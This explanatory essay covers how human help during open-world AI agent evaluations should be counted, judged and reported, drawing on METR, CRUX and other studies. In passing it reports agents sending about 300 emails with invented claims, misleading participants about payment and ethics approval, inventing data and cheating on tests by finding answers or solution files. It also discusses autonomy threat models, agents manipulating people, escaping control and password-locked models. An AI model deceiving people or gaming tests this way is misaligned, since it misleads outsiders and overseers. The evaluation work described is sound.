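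### How other tests describe the human role

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten open-world evaluations that other researchers and companies had run between February 2025 and March 2026. Almost all lacked at least one thing a reader would need: a clear statement of what the test measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or costs reported with the results.

The survey labels the human role in each test. Five tests are "setup-only", two are "monitoring", two are "collaborative", and Papailiopoulos's attempt to have agents train a computer is "mixed". These labels can be misleading. AI Village, a "setup-only" test, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity. Its organisers' review of 2025 describes a good deal of human involvement after the setup.

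From April to June 2025, people could talk to the agents in the chat. In that time the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people together for an event in a park. The organisers then closed the chat to people. From July to September they stepped in only to set new goals, or when agents seemed to give up or had technical problems they could not solve. The agents then recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed, and later in the year one of them gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

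Comparing the agents' results before and after the chat closed cannot isolate the effect of human advice, because too much else changed. Four agents worked two hours a day in the spring, and ten agents, some of them newer models, worked four to five hours a day by the end of the year. The timing is also somewhat unclear. According to the review, the agents sold $200 of merchandise after the chat had closed, but its timeline puts the closure midway through the sales competition. The chat logs are public, so readers could check how much advice the agents had received by then.

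The organisers also intervened for different purposes, and their review doesn't give the total number of interventions. They rescued Gemini 2.5 Pro with what they call an "AI mental health intervention" after it had spent two weeks acting as if it were trapped, when it was actually misclicking. In the experiment, by contrast, they stopped agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. They also told agents not to send unsolicited messages, after discovering that Claude agents had attempted about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims. These interventions protected outsiders and may have made the agents' goals harder to reach. Counting them as rescues would make the agents look more dependent on help than they were.

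Another problem is that a label for human help can be ambiguous, as with Anthropic's C compiler. In early 2026, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write the compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The result could compile the Linux operating system and passed 99% of a standard set of tests. Kapoor and colleagues label Carlini's role "monitoring", but elsewhere in the same paper they use the compiler as an example of a test with human intervention. The label therefore doesn't show whether he only watched the agents or also helped them when they got stuck.

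Better records of help would not have settled the public argument about the compiler, though. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days. Critics pointed out that the compiler, installed as supplied, failed on a basic "hello world" program. Kapoor and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about what the project measured. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they produce software people can rely on.

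Anson Ho's test at Epoch AI seems to have come closest to a no-help rule. The survey lists it as "setup-only" too. In February 2026, Ho gave Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, three real tasks from Epoch: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model with 40 parameters, writing an article about AI progress in Epoch's style, and moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. The agents partly succeeded in rebuilding the page and moving the article, but they failed at basic on-screen operations and invented data.

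If nobody helped after the start, the agents were responsible for both the successes and the faults. The invented data is the more serious of the two faults because someone would have to check every figure to fix it.

### Three interventions and two rejected papers

A later CRUX test, in the summer of 2026, was about AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the central question of one unpublished paper each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale. One paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

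Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions:

1. They repaired a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's models.
2. They extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". This day is part of the six.
3. They asked the agents to rewrite the papers because the prose was inscrutable.

The bug was a fault in the setup. The request for a rewrite was avoidable, because a competent researcher would have written a readable paper without being asked. The team extended the deadline to see the best the agents could do. The extension fits neither class, because nothing was broken and both agents had already reported that they were finished.

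Both papers still fell short despite the help, and the graders found them hard to follow. One agent used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. In the step model, both agents count as blocked. They handled the engineering well, including repairs to rented machines that kept crashing, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and did not start again when an approach failed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In the app test, people removed nearly all the obstacles to the agent's success, whereas removing obstacles here exposed a weakness that no small fix would have cured.

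The figure of three also depends on what counts. Kirgis and colleagues mention that people provided credentials and set up the repository for the agents' code, but do not list this among the three. After their repair, the scaffold restarted the session automatically whenever the bug recurred, 14 times in one run and five in the other. In the app test, a person restarted OpenClaw once, and the team counted that restart. If people had done the 19 automatic restarts by hand, the total would have been far higher, although the agents would have received much the same help.

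Encouragement can go unrecorded in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, an automated loop had another model review the paper, gave the agent the review and set it to work again. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, a person prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Only the prompts on PostTrainBench would count as human help, although both agents were pushed to keep going.

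A complete record of messages avoids some of these choices, because readers can apply their own definition of an intervention. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool that extracts such events from long transcripts, and they apply it to another run on one of the two research questions, with Claude Opus 4.7. An operator was available by chat to solve practical problems but was not supposed to direct the research. The transcript contains 57 messages from the operator, roughly one for every ten actions by the main agent. This number can't be compared with the three interventions, because it comes from a different run and not every message is necessarily an intervention; one could contain a password or just an acknowledgement.

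### What one run cannot show

Kapoor and colleagues advise against using open-world evaluations to rank models, because they run each test only once or a few times, and two runs by the same agent may differ more than runs by two different agents. Using a 95% interval, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and two failures in two attempts are compatible with a rate of up to 84%. The evidence from the research test is stronger than these ranges suggest, because the transcripts and reviews show the same weaknesses in both runs and in the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol.

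Intervention counts are an even worse basis for ranking. The agent in the app test needed five interventions and succeeded, while the research agents had three on the official list and failed. An agent that gives up early or never notices that it is stuck may not ask for help.

More runs would help, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success rates over repeated attempts, or per dollar, where they can afford it. In the app test, $1,000 would pay for about 40 rounds of building and submitting if the agent did not have to watch the queue, but each round would take up Apple reviewers' time. Repeating the test much later would also change it, since the web keeps changing and may by then contain hints or finished solutions.

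Kapoor and colleagues also admit that help makes it harder to separate what the agent achieved from what people contributed. Researchers can use logs to separate the two afterwards, but they can't be sure of catching everything in such long records. The team has published the full logs of the app test so that others can look for what it missed.

The evaluators' expectations may also affect the help they give. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the research test, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that this could influence their work. They would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", who disagree with them. These collaborators would be useful during the run as well as afterwards, because when an agent gets stuck, somebody has to decide on the spot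 whether the obstacle is incidental. A sceptic may be more likely than an enthusiast to treat it as a finding rather than a technical fault.

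## Which interventions keep a test faithful?

Sceptics and enthusiasts have less room to influence a result if evaluators decide before the run what help people may give. No single rule suits every test, because an intervention is harmless only if it doesn't affect the claim being tested, and one that is harmless in one test can ruin another.

Evaluators therefore need to decide first what claim the test should support. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), government institutes from nine countries and the European Union give similar advice. They recommend that evaluators establish why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure before designing the procedure.

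### How the rule depends on the claim

| Claim | Help that fits | Worse error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can finish alone | Repairs to faults that exist only in the test | Overstating, if people will rely on the agent; understating, if they will rely on its limits |
| The model has the ability under favourable conditions | Removing incidental obstacles, without doing any of the tested work | Understating |
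| The agent is useful with a helper | Whatever the intended helper could do, with the time counted | Overstating, in ordinary business use |
| One agent is better than another | Any help that every agent gets under the same rule | Any error that favours one agent |

A firm that leaves an agent working overnight and an official who decides whether a developer can publish a model may both be looking at the same unaided runs. The firm loses money if the score overstates what the agent can do. The official is relying on what the model can't do, so an understated score is more dangerous.

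A test meant to show that an agent can finish alone has to count the agent's ordinary slips, because nobody will be there to correct them. A score achieved with human help is a poor substitute for an unassisted one. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents have improved much more slowly on measures of reliability than on average accuracy.

Evaluators who want to test an ability under favourable conditions have to define it first. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a difficulty is an obstacle or part of the work being tested. The forgotten credentials in the app test, for example, could count as either.

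When a test is meant to measure how useful an agent is, the helper should know about as much as the people who will use the agent. Runs in which a software engineer gave the hints are weak evidence of how much time a librarian would save. Some people should also do the tasks without the agent, as in the CowPilot experiment, so that the test can measure what researchers call "uplift", the improvement that AI brings to people's performance.

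A fair ranking requires the same rule on human help for every agent, but the choice of rule can still change the ranking. In the step model, the forgetful agent and the blocked agent each finish 36% of their runs alone. With one small fix per run, the forgetful agent finishes 74% and the blocked agent 38%. The tie and the forgetful agent's clear lead are both correct results, so evaluators should always report the rule they used with the ranking.

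The International Network advises evaluators to score every model's output the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings if they want to see each model's best performance. The comparison is then fair only if evaluators put similar effort into each model, which METR did not do in its o1 test.

### Should a safety test allow small fixes?

The forum exchange about the 2023 tests was an early version of this dispute. The case for allowing fixes is strongest when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Evaluators may test the model for a month, but other people can work on its prompts, scaffold and training for years, and nobody can take the weights back.

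A fix also has to be found only once. If one sentence in the instructions stops an agent from saving passwords in temporary folders, whoever discovers it can add it to every copy without further work. A criminal can do this as easily as a legitimate user. METR's example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy explicitly covers the case where someone steals a model and then prompts or trains it to do harm. If a model failed such a test only because its instructions lacked one sentence, the result would be falsely reassuring.

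This is a good argument for fixes that somebody can write down, but a weaker one for help that a person has to give in every run. It also assumes that the agent would succeed after the fix, although agents in the experiments with helpers often failed anyway. Evaluators can address both problems by putting the fix into the prompt or scaffold and rerunning the task without human help. If they can't find a general fix, the failure was probably less trivial than it looked.

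Evaluators should look for the fix on different tasks from the ones they report, as in METR's guidelines. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. It calls failing to separate these sets of tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The opposing view is that needing help can keep an agent from being dangerous. Suppose a criminal runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each needs two minutes of human help once a day. That adds up to 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Those people need pay and instructions, and any of them might go to the police. An agent that has escaped human control may have nobody to help it.

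METR's reasoning partly supports this view. Most tasks in its protocol are routine, but a model would have to do them reliably to accumulate resources and become hard to shut down. METR argues that an agent with a 10% success rate on such tasks is extremely unlikely to complete dozens in a row. Even an agent with a 90% success rate would complete 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. If evaluators help the agent past every failure, they hide its most important weakness, which is that it can't reliably complete a long series of tasks alone.

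However, running thousands of copies can make rescues unnecessary. If 36% of 10,000 copies finish alone, the criminal gets 3,600 successes and can delete the rest. That is enough for spam, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences, but not for a crime where one clumsy attempt alerts the victim or locks the only stolen account. METR similarly distinguishes routine tasks from tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success in many attempts could be a disaster. For the latter, it would consider giving the agent ten times the resources and letting it divide them among attempts.

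The two sides are mostly right about different kinds of help. A safety test should allow a fix that somebody could make once and apply to every copy of the agent. If each copy would keep needing help, that should count as a limit on the agent's ability, unless a failed attempt loses so little that the operator can just try again. This fits METR's stated target, which is systems that can do serious harm "without humans being the bottleneck".

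People still disagree about how soon somebody would find the general fix. If a developer's team has looked for large, easy gains for a month and found none, METR considers that moderately good evidence that none exist. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may make the fix easy a year later.

### Five questions about an intervention

When a run gets stuck, the evaluators have to judge one particular piece of help. Five questions can guide them:

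- Would this help exist in the situation the claim is about? This extends the International Network's advice that a test should reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical.
- Does the help carry information about the solution? This builds on METR's distinction between a general instruction and a hint for one task.
- Could someone without expertise give it? METR uses this as a sign that a failure is spurious.
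- Did the evaluators write the rule before the run? METR wants evaluators to be able to specify a protocol in advance, and the International Network recommends agreeing on the experiments before the model arrives.
- Does the rule apply equally to every model and to the people in the human baseline? McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, require evaluators to disclose important differences between the AI test and the human one.

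This set of questions is a synthesis, not an established checklist. Only the questions about expertise and advance rules come directly from the guidance.

The answers to these questions can conflict. Resetting a password takes no expertise and reveals nothing about how to make a web page, but nobody would be there to do it at midnight in a library that closes at six. An expert's hint reveals a great deal, but it may be help the agent would get in a research laboratory. The question about the real situation should take priority, because the claim being tested is about that situation. The other questions help in judging how much the help could distort the result.

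Evaluators can't write rules in advance for every obstacle on the open web. If they have to improvise, they can mark the decision as unplanned and report the result with and without it. The research agents' 24-hour extension is a good candidate for this.

The agent should know the rule on human help too. METR counts it as a spurious failure if an agent waits for approval that will never come or tries to ask an absent person for clarification. In an office, the same agent might be right to ask. Unless the instructions specify who is available and for what, the evaluators are partly testing whether the agent can guess the rule.

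Agents can also get help from sources other than people. CAISI has found that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests, and the International Network gives examples such as searching for benchmark answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. An agent that reads the answer gets far more help than one whose password somebody reset, but a count of human interventions would leave that help out.

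### Six kinds of help

The table applies these questions to six common cases. For a ranking, every agent should get the same treatment, whichever column the evaluators choose.

| Help | Finishing alone | Ability under favourable conditions | Usefulness with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed server | Only if the fault belongs to the test | Yes | Yes, timed if the user would have to do it |
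| Solve a CAPTCHA | Not if the agent would meet one in real use | Yes, if getting past it is not the ability under test | Yes, timed |
| Override a refusal | No | Yes | Only if the user could do so |
| Reset a lost password | No | Preferably replace with a general instruction and a new run | Yes, timed |
| Correct a wrong file path | Only if the evaluators supplied it | Same, but they may show the agent the error message | Yes, timed |
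| Suggest a method | No | No | Only if the intended helper would know it |

Whether evaluators should step in when a server crashes depends on the job being tested. A fault in their equipment is usually no evidence about the agent, but servers also crash in real use. If a company wants an agent to keep its website running overnight, recovering from a crash is part of the job, and the evaluators might even cause one on purpose.

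How a test should treat refusals depends on who would be using the model. A thief with a copy of the weights could probably train the refusals away, so METR treats them as spurious. Someone using the product through a website can't do that, so a test of what the public can do with it should leave the refusals in place. A firm would count a refusal to do legitimate work as a failure, whatever the reason.

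Removing refusals can also weaken the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that training a model to always be helpful may degrade its performance. They recommend testing both versions, because an evaluator who tests only the unrestricted one could underestimate the risk.

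In the lost-password case, a general instruction is better than a reset because evaluators can test the instruction on many tasks. If they can do only one run, they can reset the password and report the run as assisted.

How evaluators should handle a wrong file path depends on who made the error. If it was in their instructions, they should correct it for every model and for the people in the baseline, and rerun any earlier model it affected. If the agent mistyped the path in its own script, showing it the error message helps it less than giving it the correct path, because the agent could have got the message by running the script and still has to work out what to do.

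A hint about method is the hardest kind to justify, even when it is short. Papailiopoulos's suggestion to handle numbers as bytes was only one sentence long, but it came from an expert, so the guided run is not evidence that a user who can't program would have got the same result.

### Why the CAPTCHA changes sides

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent in their app test that it could freely hand CAPTCHAs to a human. This was sensible because they were testing whether it could get an app through Apple's process, and reading distorted letters has little to do with that.

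Suppose instead that a website's owner wants to know whether agents can open accounts in bulk. The CAPTCHA is there to stop them. If an evaluator solves it, the test no longer includes the defence the owner wanted to check, so the agent's success afterwards doesn't answer the owner's question.

Even in that test, the owner needs to know how much human time each account requires, as well as whether the agent can open one alone. If the agent fails at the CAPTCHA and a person needs ten seconds to solve it, 10,000 accounts would take about 28 hours of human work, which a spammer might be willing to pay for.

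The answer changes again if the claim is that an agent can survive and acquire resources without its developers. METR's protocol counts an agent as autonomous even if it gets help by hiring or manipulating people. An agent that earns money, finds a person to solve the puzzle and pays them passes that part of the test. If the evaluators solve it, they supply help the agent was supposed to obtain itself. The staff in the TaskRabbit run did much the same when they provided the money and the idea of hiring someone.

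The best models can now solve many CAPTCHAs themselves, so evaluators should let the agent try before they step in, whatever claim the test is meant to support. Otherwise, they may record that the agent needed help when it didn't.

### Who benefits from calling a failure small?

A developer can have opposite interests in the same failure, such as a lost password. The loss looks like bad luck that deserves another run when the developer is advertising the product, but like welcome evidence of the model's limits when it is testing for dangerous autonomy.

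Evaluators can change the measured success rate substantially by choosing which runs to repeat. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs. An evaluator who finds a reason to repeat every failure once, and keeps the second result, will report a success rate of about 75%. If the evaluator repeats every success instead, the reported rate will be about 25%. Each decision to repeat a run might look reasonable, since long runs usually contain something odd.

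A developer can easily make a model score low, and so look safe, by leaving small failures uncorrected. It doesn't need to interfere with the test. METR points out that models are usually trained as helpful assistants and are poorly prepared for long independent work. If the developer makes little effort at elicitation, the model will do badly on any task of this kind, including tasks the developer has never seen.

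METR proposes several safeguards against this. Outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report. Failing that, the developer could state publicly that it had tried its best, in the hope that a whistleblower would expose a false statement. In its guidelines, METR also asks the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to beat their score.

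Evaluators can also test their own procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They run the whole procedure without the password. If their elicitation is good enough, the model should score about as high as it would with the password. METR suggests this check but does not require it.

People who worry about AI risk are tempted to do the opposite and dismiss too many failures as trivial. One remedy would be to have reviewers classify failures without knowing which model produced them or what decision depends on the result. This would extend a precaution from grading, where McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to report whether human graders knew if an answer came from a person or a model.

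### What should evaluators report?

If evaluators publish the unaided and assisted scores side by side, readers can choose the one that fits their question. They can also use the difference to judge why the agent fails. If one small fix per run raises the score a lot, the agent mostly forgets steps. It is probably blocked if the score barely changes.

In a closed test environment, the unaided and assisted scores can come from the same runs. When an agent gets stuck, the evaluators save the state of the computer, then let one copy continue alone and help the other. This avoids counting the unaided run as a failure when the agent would have recovered a few minutes later. The method doesn't work on a live platform such as the App Store, because evaluators can't restore Apple's systems to an earlier state.

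Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting precisely when, why and how people step in. A useful log would also record what the help cost and what the agent learned from it. For the library's web page, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Point in the task | Page finished on the test computer but not published |
| Reason | The agent could not find its password |
| Action | A person reset the password and sent the new one |
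| Information supplied | The password only |
| Human time | Two minutes |
| Rule | Written before the run; allowed for the assisted score only |
| Result with help | The agent published the page |
| Result without help | The agent failed in four of five continuations from the same point |

With this information, a reader who disagrees with the evaluators' classification can apply a different one, which isn't possible from a total such as "one avoidable intervention".

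Transcripts let readers check the log of human help and look for help that nobody recorded. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and label each one as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Readers could then see which repairs were made during dry runs, as some were in the app test. Kapoor and colleagues go further and want evaluators to publish the logs.

Some transcripts are unsafe to publish, since a record of a successful cyberattack could serve as instructions for the next one. For sensitive details in chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues let developers show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement instead. Evaluators could handle dangerous agent transcripts the same way.

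### How far do the published standards go?

| Source | Subject | Help during a run | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Dangerous autonomy | Correct spurious failures and leave real ones | An explanation of every run that fell short of the best score |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Reports on chemical and biological tests | No criterion specifically about it | Safeguards, elicitation, alternative conditions and human baselines |
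| International Network | Automated tests of models | Outside its scope | Every change to the procedure, plus full logs |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Open-world evaluations | Allowed if documented | Published logs and costs |

METR gives the most detailed rules on what to fix, but a company choosing an agent to work unattended would need to reverse several of them.

STREAM is stricter about disclosure. It has 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Developers must disclose which safeguards were active and whether they set their thresholds before or after the test. For tests of agents, they must also describe the scaffold, the tools and what counted as success.

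One of the criteria asks for results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, preferably in a table for easy comparison. In the sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues provide, a fictional model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with the better scaffold, more resources and the best of five attempts. A row for runs with human help would fit naturally into such a table.

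But a developer can also get full credit on this criterion by stating that it ran no such comparison and explaining why. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A report could satisfy every criterion even if the evaluators had made poor decisions about which failures to fix, though readers would have a better chance of noticing.

Official guidance in 2026 mostly doesn't cover human help. The International Network excludes agent tests, uplift studies and open-world evaluations from its guide. It refers readers to METR's protocol and CAISI's draft, among other sources, for agents, and to Kapoor and colleagues for open-world evaluations. CAISI's draft covers agents only on automated benchmarks, where there is usually nobody to step in. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

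The claim about how useful an agent is with a human helper may be the first to get its own official rules. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. NIST is the US standards agency that houses CAISI, and "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now lists among its topics. An uplift study tests the person and the AI together, and uses a comparison group without the AI to show how much of the result people could have achieved anyway.
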